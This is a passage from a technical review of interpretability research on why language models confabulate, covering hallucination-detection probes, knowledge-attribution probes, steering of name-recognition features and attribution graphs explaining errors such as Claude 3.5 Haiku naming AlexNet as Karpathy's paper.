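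The labels have a related weakness, because a name counts as known if the model got two facts about it right, even if it guessed them or got other facts wrong. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this and say they needed only a reasonable separation. Random labelling mistakes would tend to make the separation look worse than it is, but discarding the names in between makes it look better. The model also seems particularly likely to confabulate about those names, since it knows a little about them.

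They therefore searched for a different signal at the end of the question, when the model has read all of it. They used the chat version of an older model, Gemma 2B, left out questions it declined to answer, and compared feature activity before right and wrong answers. The feature that best separated the two had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it responds to passages about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

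An AUROC of 0.732 measures only how well the feature ranks right and wrong answers against each other, so it does not mean that a flagged answer has a 73% chance of being wrong. If the feature's values followed bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, a cutoff halfway between the two averages would catch about 67% of errors and flag 33% of correct answers. If one answer in ten were wrong, only about 18% of the flagged answers would be errors.

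So we can infer little about any single answer from a high value. A high value would also be a strange explanation of an error, since uncertainty is a reason to decline. If the feature was active and the model answered anyway, we would still need to find out what overrode it.

### Detecting invented names as the model writes

Later probes are much more accurate, partly because they use the answer as well as the question. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They asked models for detailed text on subjects such as famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and labelled it as supported or not.

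The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

The probe reads the stream at about 95% of the network's depth and estimates the probability that each token is part of something invented. A name or date gets the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of a year. On Llama 3.3 70B, a plain probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and one trained together with small additions to the model's layers reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71.

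The better probe still caught only about 70% of the invented items at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues also used probes to make the model stop and output "I don't know" when any token scored too high. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe improved accuracy on the questions the model still attempted, but reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of its correct answers.

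Higher accuracy would not make these probes able to tell a cause of an error from its consequence. They read the activity at a token after the model has already chosen that token, so the signal may be a consequence of the error. Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe on one model works nearly as well on text that another model wrote, typically losing only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC. Much of the signal must therefore be available to any model that reads the text, including one whose activity can't have caused the mistake.

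The probes also target invented entities, but many false claims wrongly connect real ones, such as Karpathy and the AlexNet paper. Obeso and colleagues list these relational errors as a central limitation. However, the probes do catch some mistakes beyond their training, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.89 on answers to mathematics problems, which contain few names.

### Memory or prompt?

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained another kind of probe to tell whether an answer comes from the model's memory or from text in the prompt. If a false answer comes from memory, the next step is to search the training data for its cause. If it comes from the prompt, that search may be a waste of time.

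To get reliable labels, the researchers built prompts in which the model could get a name from only one source, either its memory or the prompt. They started with Wikipedia passages and tested whether the model could recall a name in the passage without seeing it. They removed the names it could recall, so that it had to complete the passage from memory, and left in the names it couldn't, so that it had to copy them. They collected about 25,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

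The best probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.96 when reading the last token of the answer. (F1 combines the share of cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and macro-F1 averages it over both sources.) A probe on the first word of the answer, before the whole name had appeared, still reached 0.91 to 0.93. Classifiers that saw only the text of the prompts scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording accounts for some of the probes' success but not most of it.

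In training, every answer from memory is about a fact stored in the model and every answer from the prompt is about one that isn't, so a probe could do well by detecting only whether the fact is stored. Brink and colleagues tested this with questions that the model could answer from either source. The probe attributed 87.1% of those answers to the prompt, which it should not have done if it were detecting only stored facts. When they paired stored facts with irrelevant passages, it attributed 92% of answers to memory, so it wasn't just detecting the presence of a passage either.

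A harder test put the correct answer in an unrelated passage as a decoy. A simple probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541, close to chance. The simple probe therefore seems to detect something about the source, but it also relies on matching words.

The model made more errors when it used the wrong source. Errors were up to about 70% more common when it needed its memory but relied on a misleading passage, and about 30% more common when it needed the passage but relied on memory. Many errors remained even when the model used the right source. The Karpathy question came with no passage, so the probe would presumably indicate memory, but that would not explain what was wrong with the memory or how the model used it.

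### Errors that look like memories

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal signals mainly show whether a model is recalling something, and only indirectly whether it is right. For example, a model can use Barack Obama's strong association with Chicago to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct, or to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is false. They expected the two cases to look much alike inside the model.

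To test this, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 sentences to complete and divided the errors by how much each depended on the name. They blocked attention from the name's tokens and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. An error counted as associated with the name if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

| What the detector used (Llama 3 8B) | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
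| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activity at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the name | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The numbers are AUROCs for telling each kind of error from correct answers. Every detector did well on unassociated errors. On associated errors, the answer's probability and the name's popularity were useless, and the probes were only moderately better.

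Training the model to decline had the same weakness. After Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but it also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

Some of this difference could come from how they sorted the errors. They labelled an error as associated when it depended strongly on attention to the name, so attention in these errors would be expected to resemble attention in correct answers. They acknowledge this, and point out that separate interventions on the vectors at the name and at the last token gave the same pattern.

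Associated errors were also the minority, at 16% of Llama's errors. They were more common for the most popular names, where 14% of all answers were associated errors, 34% were unassociated errors and 52% were correct. So even an error about a famous person is more likely to be the kind that a probe can detect. The Karpathy error is probably harder to detect, if Lindsey and colleagues are right that the model answered with AlexNet because of his association with deep learning.

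No one seems to have replied to Cheang and colleagues directly, but some results suggest that their conclusion is too strong for certain models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with classifiers that saw only the question, because a probe may do well simply by recognising hard questions. On a new set of 784 questions, internal activity from Qwen3 1.7B improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. But on two other sets, activity from Llama 3.2 3B improved them by 21 to 25 points, and about 81% of its advantage remained when Kazei trained a probe on one set and tested it on another.

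Kazei did not separate associated from unassociated errors, so the Llama probe might still be detecting recall. Tong and colleagues' detector is better evidence on this point, because it detected errors well from internal activity alone on questions where Llama 3.1 8B had the relevant facts. But the task was to choose between two given names, and the same method did much worse on Qwen2.5 7B. Whether an associated error can be detected seems to depend a lot on the model and the question.

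### Does the model normally use the signal?

Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by steering, but the vector they added was about twice as long as the whole residual stream vector. Adding a vector that large could affect refusals through parts of the model that the feature does not normally influence.

Che and Li repeated the experiment with the same unknown-name feature. Steering the feature at the published strength raised abstention on 400 questions from 33% to 79%. They then changed the feature only at the name's last token, using 400 new questions. Setting it to a high value that still occurs naturally raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to the far higher value that the published steering reaches raised abstention by 12 points.

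They also tested the known-name feature by asking the model about the same thing under a common name and a rare one. The model was more accurate when asked about the game *Battlefield Play4Free* than about "BFP4F", and across 500 such pairs the common name improved accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the feature's value recovered none.

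In their main test, Che and Li swapped natural values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown names. They measured what fraction of that gap they could create by copying the unknown name's value into the known-name question, and what fraction they could remove by copying the other way. They also tried this with a broader signal, the difference between the average stream vectors for known and unknown names.

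| Signal swapped | Gap created in questions about known names | Gap removed in questions about unknown names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difference of averages, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference of averages, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four single-feature results differs reliably from zero. The method can detect large effects, since a set of grammar features in another model scored about 0.95 in both directions. So neither published feature is probably a major cause of abstention by itself.

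The broader signals worked better, and the Llama result is close to the evidence needed for the Karpathy explanation, which implies that the model would have declined to answer if his name had looked unfamiliar. In Llama, making a known name look unfamiliar produced 89% of the usual gap in abstention. Making an unknown name look familiar barely increased how often the model answered, perhaps because other tokens or later components also carried the information. Che and Li edited only one token, so this small effect does not rule out a larger role for recognition across the whole prompt.

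Other groups have also found signals that are easy to detect but have little effect on the model's behaviour when changed. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places such as Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly, so the information was present in the model. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Amplifying one autoencoder feature for unfamiliar names by up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined to answer.

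Galeone and colleagues found that the direction separating real from invented names was nearly perpendicular to one that produces refusals, at about 83 degrees. The angle is not decisive, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and the researchers conclude that it does not predict whether steering will work. The perfect separation may also have come partly from the spelling of the names, since the size of a name's vector before the first layer was enough to classify 83% of the names correctly.

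In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a similar recognition feature in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, with an AUROC of 0.814. Steering that feature alone did not make the model better at choosing when to decline. Ablating 200 features together raised wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and reduced right answers from 8% to zero. A strong effect on confabulation is therefore not enough to show that a set of features normally controls it.

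The same caution applies to features that predict wrong answers in general. Chen and colleagues picked the 100 features in Gemma 2 9B that most directly favoured the wrong word over the right one, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier's accuracy cannot establish that these features cause errors, though Chen and colleagues describe them as mechanistically responsible. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Gemma 3 and multiple-choice questions. The classifier predicted errors, but changing the features did not significantly increase the rate at which wrong answers became right. They reported that 95.5% of the features tracked superficial properties such as the letter of the answer or the layout of the prompt.

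That last figure probably exaggerates the problem. Nourbakhsh and colleagues ranked features on four such properties and, when selecting their own, rejected any in the top fifth on even one. If the four rankings were unrelated, about 59% of features would be rejected by chance. The features they selected after this filtering shifted the model's preferences between answers more than random features did, but they also rarely changed a wrong answer into a right one.

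### What a recognition signal could explain

Kazei's experiments on Qwen3 1.7B show that the decision to answer can be separate from the content of the answer. Pushing the residual stream towards refusal just before the first word made most confabulations begin like refusals, typically with "As". Only about a third became actual refusals, and in the rest the model went back to answering. Forcing the model to start with the same word, without changing the stream, produced refusals at the same rate.

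Pushing the other way turned most refusals into confabulations but left the correct answers unchanged. The direction therefore seems to affect mainly how the response begins. If it carried the model's knowledge, the push should have made the correct answers worse. All the refusals in this set were responses to questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year, so the result may not apply to refusals triggered by an unfamiliar name.

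Claude 3.5 Haiku plausibly answered the Karpathy question in part because it recognised his name, and Lindsey and colleagues found features with a similar role in that model. To support this explanation for this one error, a researcher would give Karpathy's name the recognition values that occur naturally for a name like Josh Batson's and see whether the model then declined to answer. Even if it did, the test wouldn't explain why the model chose AlexNet, because that choice must depend on what the model retrieved about Karpathy and how it turned that into a title.

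## Which internal steps produced the wrong answer?

To learn why Claude 3.5 Haiku named AlexNet, a researcher would have to follow the computation from Karpathy's name to the title. Researchers first applied the methods for doing this to correct answers and later adapted them to errors.

### Two ways for recall to fail

Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching, in 2022 to find where GPT models store facts. The method starts with a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The capital city of France is". The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "France" so that the model no longer answers "Paris", then restores the original output of one component at a time. If restoring a component brings back "Paris", that component carried information that the answer depended on.

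Later studies suggested that a model recalls such a fact in two steps. MLP layers first add many facts about France to the residual stream at the word "France". Attention heads in later layers then select the fact the prompt asks for and copy it to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the step that fails when the answer is wrong.

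The researchers gave three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts, each with one right answer. To sort the errors, they applied the logit lens to what each MLP layer added at the end of the subject's name. The logit lens calculates which words would rank highest if an intermediate vector were the model's final one. If the right answer was among the top 1% of words in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved the fact but then failed to select it. Otherwise, they concluded that it had not retrieved the fact.

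| | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts completed correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors in retrieving the fact | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors in selecting the fact | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The last two rows give rough shares of each model's errors. The top 1% of Llama 2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, so a fact could count as retrieved when it was barely present. The logit lens is also least accurate in early layers, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and much of the retrieval happens there, so a fact could count as missing because the lens could not read it.

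They then tested the diagnosis by intervention. For a wrong answer $o'$ and a right answer $o$, they measured

$$y=\log\frac{p(o'\mid\text{prompt})}{p(o\mid\text{prompt})}$$

which is positive when the model prefers the wrong answer. This time, the noise had to repair the answer instead of destroying it. The researchers added noise to the subject's name, kept the cases where the model then preferred the right answer, and transferred one component's output between the noisy run and the original one. For retrieval errors, the largest effects came from MLPs in early layers at the subject's name. For selection errors, they came from attention in late layers, just before the answer.

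So the intervention's results matched the sorting. However, the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the transfer, so it is hard to tell whether these components were necessary for the errors or sufficient to produce them.

Because $y$ compares only two answers, random noise can lower it by making the wrong answer less likely, even if the model still doesn't give the right one. The noise reversed the model's preference in 55% of attempts on selection errors and 14% on retrieval errors. Yu and colleagues explain this difference by saying that in selection errors the model had already retrieved the right answer and was one step away from giving it. A simpler explanation may be that the noise blurred the subject's name and so weakened its association with the wrong answer. In selection errors, the subject's input vector was more closely aligned with the wrong answer's vector than with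 the right one's (1.69 against 1.17).

They also fine-tuned the models to raise the right answer in the MLP outputs and to favour it over the wrong one in the attention outputs. On rephrased versions of questions that Llama 2 had got wrong, this method reached 47.6% accuracy, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also preserved 95.5% of the answers that had been right, compared with 82.3%. These gains suggest that both kinds of component matter, but they don't show what caused any particular error.

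Selection could fail because attention heads in late layers attend less to unfamiliar names, as in Ferrando and colleagues' study. It could also fail because heads that focus on a distinguishing word lose their influence, as in Huang and colleagues' work on overshadowing.

Cheang and colleagues' "associated" errors also look like selection errors, because the name is strongly linked to the wrong answer. Yet associated errors were a small minority in Llama 3 8B, while selection errors were the large majority in Llama 2. The models and definitions differ, so neither result is a good estimate of how often a model stores the right answer but outputs a wrong one.

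Even a perfect version of this diagnosis would explain little about why the model favoured AlexNet. Each MLP layer and attention head handles many kinds of information, so learning that late attention failed would not show what information it carried or why that information favoured AlexNet. Answering those questions requires studying units smaller than whole layers.

### How to build an attribution graph

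An attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others, and to the output word, for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first step is to train a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates what the MLP layers compute. Most individual neurons in an MLP respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same vector that it reads, but a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. It can therefore take the MLP's place in the computation:

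$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell})\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. Each feature reads from one layer but, because of the sum, can write to that layer and every later one. This avoids long chains of near-identical features that pass a signal along. Training reduces the gap between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true output, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

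Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. This model is too inaccurate to explain the original by itself. On prompts that a small 18-layer test model got right with less than 80% confidence, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original 50% of the time.

The second step corrects the replacement for the prompt being studied. At each layer and token position, the researchers add an error node, which supplies whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also freeze the rescaling of the stream and the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each position, at the values both had when the original model read the prompt. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model, but it may reach that output in a different way. The error nodes have no interpretation and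 no incoming connections, so a path traced back to one stops there.

With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum, and the researchers can calculate how much every earlier feature contributed to it. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source, $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection and $h_t$ is the target's total input. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a feature for declining to answer receives 3 from features that respond to any chat prompt. A familiar-name feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of −0.5, so it contributes −2. The total is 1, and if the declining feature needs 1.5 to become active, the familiar name has switched it off.

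These contributions cover the information that attention heads carried from one word to another, but not why the heads attended to those words. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the model correctly completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns.

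Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the third step is to prune the graph, keeping the features and connections that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so the researchers group them by hand. For instance, the acronym graph has three features for different forms of the word "digital", which can be grouped because all that matters here is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping but found no method that worked well enough.

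The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by changing features in that model. They might set a group of features to the opposite of its usual activity, then check whether later groups and the output change as the graph predicts. Their technique holds the MLP outputs fixed across a range of layers, which guarantees some agreement between the graph and the later features, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in what the model writes as the most important evidence.

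In a simple case of correct recall, the 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. One path in the resulting graph ran from "plays" and "sport" to features for naming a sport, which raised the scores of basketball, football and others. The other ran from Jordan's name to basketball features, which raised the score of basketball and lowered that of football. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly changed the score for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other path.

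The effects of the two paths add up, and the model answers "basketball" because it fits both the name and the question. The model could give a false answer in the same way if that answer fit both well enough. This differs a little from the account in which late heads select one fact from many.

### Why the model would not guess Michael Batkin's sport

Claude 3.5 Haiku apologised and declined when asked in a chat to name Michael Batkin's sport in one word. Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for the first word of the apology.

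Features related to sports pushed the model to name a sport, as they did for Jordan, but a stronger path pushed it towards the apology. That path centred on a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "can't answer". In ordinary text, these features respond when an assistant corrects a user's premise or admits that it lacks information. In the graph, their input came directly from features that respond to almost any conversation between a human and an assistant. So the model seems to decline every question unless something stops it.

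The "can't answer" features also received input from a group of features for unfamiliar names. This group got input from the words "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names, so it also seems to be active by default whenever a name comes up.

If the model declines by default, a familiar name should suppress that response. Lindsey and colleagues checked this by asking the same question about Michael Jordan, and the model answered correctly. The "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive. In the graph, features for known names and known answers inhibited them, and features specific to Michael Jordan activated those inhibiting features.

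When the researchers turned the "known answer" features up in the Batkin question, the model named what looked like a random sport, such as chess. Turning the same features down in the Jordan question sometimes made it reply with a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The prompt required a one-word answer, so these replies may be the closest it could come to declining.

Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question, however, did not make the model decline. Jordan's name was still activating the features that suppress "can't answer", so this result does not contradict the graph outright, but it does mean that the unfamiliar-name signal cannot override strong recognition by itself. Lindsey and colleagues also had to use changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

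The account suggests that fine-tuning may have taught the model to decline by default in its role as an assistant, while pretraining taught it which names are familiar. The model would then be likely to confabulate when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model hasn't learned the fact needed to answer the question.

### From Josh Batson to Andrej Karpathy

The question about Karpathy's papers seems to be such a case. Lindsey and colleagues first looked at the question about Josh Batson, which the model declined to answer. The graph closely resembled the one for Batkin. The "can't answer" features received input from general assistant features and from two features for unknown names, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active. Turning those features on weakened the "can't answer" features and led the model to invent an answer, and activating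 them more strongly increased the effect.

In the Karpathy question, several of the features that had responded to Michael Jordan were also active, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" and unknown-name features. When the researchers turned these shared features down far enough, the features for declining became more active, and eventually the model refused to name a paper.

| Question about | Change to the model | Result |
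| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Batkin | Turn up "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan | Turn down "known answer" features | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or similar |
| Michael Jordan | Turn up unfamiliar-name features | Does not refuse |
| Josh Batson | Turn up "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | Turn down known-name and "known answer" features | Refuses, if the change is large enough |

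The Karpathy experiment passes the basic counterfactual test, because the false answer disappeared when the researchers removed the suspected cause and ran the same prompt. The Batson experiment tested the reverse by adding the same signal, which produced a new false answer. Few other confabulations have both kinds of evidence for their cause.

The size of the changes remains a weakness. The "known answer" features were inactive in the Batson question, so setting them to zero in the Karpathy question would recreate that part of the natural difference between the names. Lindsey and colleagues usually inhibit a feature more strongly, by setting it to a negative multiple of its original activity. If the model refuses only when the recognition features are set below zero, they can influence the decision, but something else may normally account for much of the difference between Batson and Karpathy.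 Che and Li found small effects at natural values in Gemma, which is a good reason to take this possibility seriously.

The name "known answer" cannot be quite right either, because these features were active in the Karpathy question even though the model answered it wrongly. They may respond to a sense that the subject is famous, or that questions of this kind usually have answers. The causal result holds whatever we call them, but predictions about new prompts depend on what the features respond to.

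All of this concerns why the model answered, but its choice of AlexNet is much less well explained. Lindsey and colleagues think the model guessed from Karpathy's field, but they inferred this from what people know about him, and none of the interventions tested it.

The two choices happen at different points in the text. The answer began "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", so the model had committed to giving a title several words before it wrote one. The graphs that explain refusal trace back from the beginning of the answer. Explaining the title would require another graph, traced back from the title.

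The error might have begun only at the second word of the title. The AlexNet paper's full title is *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, but Karpathy did co-author a 2015 paper called *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. "ImageNet" could therefore have been the start of a true answer until the model wrote "Classification" instead of "Large".

This suggests that, rather than guessing from Karpathy's field, the model may have partly recalled that he co-authored an ImageNet paper and then completed the title with that of the more famous one. That would be knowledge overshadowing, or one of the selection errors that Yu and colleagues describe. To test which explanation is right, a researcher could trace the difference in score between "Classification" and "Large" and suppress the features for deep learning at each word. If the model was guessing from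 Karpathy's field, suppressing these features should make "ImageNet" much less likely. If it had recalled his actual paper, "ImageNet" should be less affected, and the contribution of the famous title should appear at the next word.

### When does an error become fixed?

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) look for the layer where an error becomes inevitable. In one example, OLMo 2 answered yes to "I am at a concert. I see a bass. Is it a fish?"

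Their procedure combines several older ones. They identify the components that mattered most, use patching to measure how the representation of a word changes in those layers, and apply Sun and colleagues' search for trigger words to connect the changes to the prompt. From this they build a network of concepts for each layer, with a strength $s_p$ for each pathway $p$ between concepts. The score for a layer is the share of the total strength that belongs to the correct reading:

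$$\text{DSS}=\frac{\sum_{p\in\text{correct}}s_p}{\sum_{p\in\text{all}}s_p}$$

DSS stands for distributional semantics strength. If the pathways linking "bass" to music have a total strength of 3 and those linking it to fish total 1, the score is 0.75. Bhatia and colleagues mark three layers as the score falls. The wrong reading starts to compete at the onset and becomes stronger than the right one at the inversion point. By the commitment layer, the right reading has collapsed and the wrong one has stabilised. When Qwen 3 confused a river bank with a financial one, the financial reading began to compete at layer 15 and had stabilised by layer 28.

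Another example from Bhatia and colleagues is closer to the Karpathy error. A prompt required the model to identify Elon Ganor, but "Elon" together with "tech" led it to Elon Musk. They describe this as a fast pathway, based on common associations, overpowering a slower one that uses the context. They acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the two pathways and call this explanation a testable hypothesis.

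The paper's main quantitative evidence is a correlation of −0.863 between a model's average DSS and its rate of hallucination. But a low score in the final layer means that the model's last internal state favours the wrong reading, so some correlation with wrong answers is almost unavoidable. A correlation across models also cannot identify the cause of a single error.

They report that their explanations were more faithful than those of ten other methods, averaging 0.71 on a test of confusing contexts, compared with 0.62 for the next best. Part of this score depends on whether the explanation, when simulated, reaches the correct conclusion. That is a strange requirement for explaining an error, because a faithful account of why a model gave a wrong answer should lead to the wrong answer.

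To show that a commitment layer is a point of no return, a researcher would have to intervene before and after it and find that only the earlier interventions change the answer. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, ran a similar test on a well-known arithmetic mistake. When asked "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?", Llama 3.1 8B chose 9.11 if the prompt used the labels "Q:" and "A:", but answered correctly if the same question ended with "Answer:".

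The logit lens showed the two runs separating at layer 25 of 32. In the correct run, "9" became the most likely next token. In the wrong run, it stayed at 0.3% and "both" was more likely. Sandoval describes "9" as the beginning of the right answer, but it is also the beginning of "9.11". The separation therefore shows when the correct run settled on naming a number, but not when it settled on the right one.

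Copying whole layers from the correct run into the wrong one, around layer 25, produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output corrected the answer at layer 10 but at no other layer, including 9 and 11. Copying the attention output from the wrong run into the correct one at layer 10 caused the error in the format that had given the correct answer. The logit lens first showed a clear difference at layer 25, 15 layers after the layer where an intervention could change the answer.

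The study also found a difference between the wrong and correct runs that turned out not to cause the error. Format tokens, such as labels and markers, accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output in the wrong run and 59.4% in the correct one. Sandoval first suspected that they were crowding out the numbers, but varying their share between 40% and 60% had no effect on the error.

Sandoval's results are strong evidence about one prompt, but weak evidence about how the model compares decimals in general. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes out of 1,000, but the model always output its most probable word, so repeating the prompt mostly repeated the same computation. The error occurred in two of five pairs of decimals. The repair worked for the pair 9.8 and 9.11 but failed for 10.9 and 10.11.

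Sandoval also found that any eight of layer 10's even-numbered heads were enough for the repair, while seven were too few and the odd-numbered heads never worked. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so a clean division between even and odd would be very surprising. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

If the cause does lie in the attention patterns at layer 10, an attribution graph would have trouble finding it, because the graph holds the attention patterns from the wrong run fixed and traces only the rest of the computation. It could show which features led the model to choose 9.11, but not why the labels "Q:" and "A:" changed where the model attended.

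### Tracing the wrong answer itself

The same arithmetic mistake has another possible explanation. Transluce, a research lab, built a tool that groups a model's active neurons by topic and lets users suppress them. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, one user said that Llama answered zero when asked how many r's are in "berry". The tool showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "rs" also abbreviates rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, Llama answered two.

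The commenter compared this with correcting the 9.8 and 9.11 mistake. An explanation of that type would be that "9.11" activates a non-decimal meaning, such as a date or a Bible verse, in which 11 comes after 8. Sandoval's explanation concerns the format of the prompt instead. Both could be true, since the format could determine how strongly the irrelevant meaning competes. To test them together, one could suppress the irrelevant neurons in both formats and check whether the repair at layer 10 also makes those neurons less active. The berry example is only an anecdote, but it provides a cause for the particular wrong answer and an intervention that removes it, which the AlexNet explanation does not.

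Many models generate confident claims that a seahorse emoji exists, although it does not, and then produce the wrong symbols in its place. According to an explanation reproduced in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a model can write an emoji only if the model's final vector is close to that emoji's stored vector. Here, the model builds a vector that combines "seahorse" with "emoji", but no token matches it, so a different token gets the highest score.

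This explains the wrong symbol well, since the model can represent the right idea and still have no symbol for it. It does not explain why the model claimed that the emoji existed. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes two suggestions from Theia Vogel, who investigated the behaviour. Many people also believe the emoji exists, so the models may have learned the belief from their writing. Alternatively, the models may have generalised from other sea animals that have emoji. Only the first suggestion requires the training text to contain the false claim.

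In May 2025, Anthropic released open-source software for building attribution graphs, which let other groups trace errors in models with public weights. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended it to images in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* and used it on Gemma 3 4B. They showed the model an image of a hand with six fingers and the words "The number of fingers in the image is", and the model answered five.

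The graph, traced back from the wrong answer, showed a direct path from the image to features for the number five, and from there to the output "5". A visual feature that combined the appearance of a hand with the number five seemed to drive this path. The model was apparently recalling how many fingers hands have instead of counting the ones in the picture. The score for "6" was no higher than the scores for unrelated digits such as 7 and 1.

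Yang and colleagues found no feature for six, or for six objects, in this graph, even though the model has features that respond to groups of three objects. They suspect that the image-processing part of the model never passed on information about the extra finger, or that the model didn't use it. But a feature's absence from the graph is weak evidence that the model lacked the information. The transcoder may have failed to learn a feature for six, in which case the count would be hidden in the error nodes, or pruning may have removed a weak signal.

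For other images, the researchers tested their graphs by intervention. When they suppressed the features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the model's output changed accordingly. They report no such test for the six-fingered hand. Suppressing the visual feature for a five-fingered hand would show whether it caused the answer "5". If the model then answered "6", information about the extra finger must have reached the layers that produce the answer, but the association with five had overridden it. If the model gave some other number, that information might never have reached those layers.

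## How far can an internal explanation of one error be trusted?

The explanation of the Karpathy error comes from a method that often fails. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this hard to quantify. The examples they published are the successes, so they show that certain mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku but not how common those mechanisms are. The researchers found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined, for example. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words.

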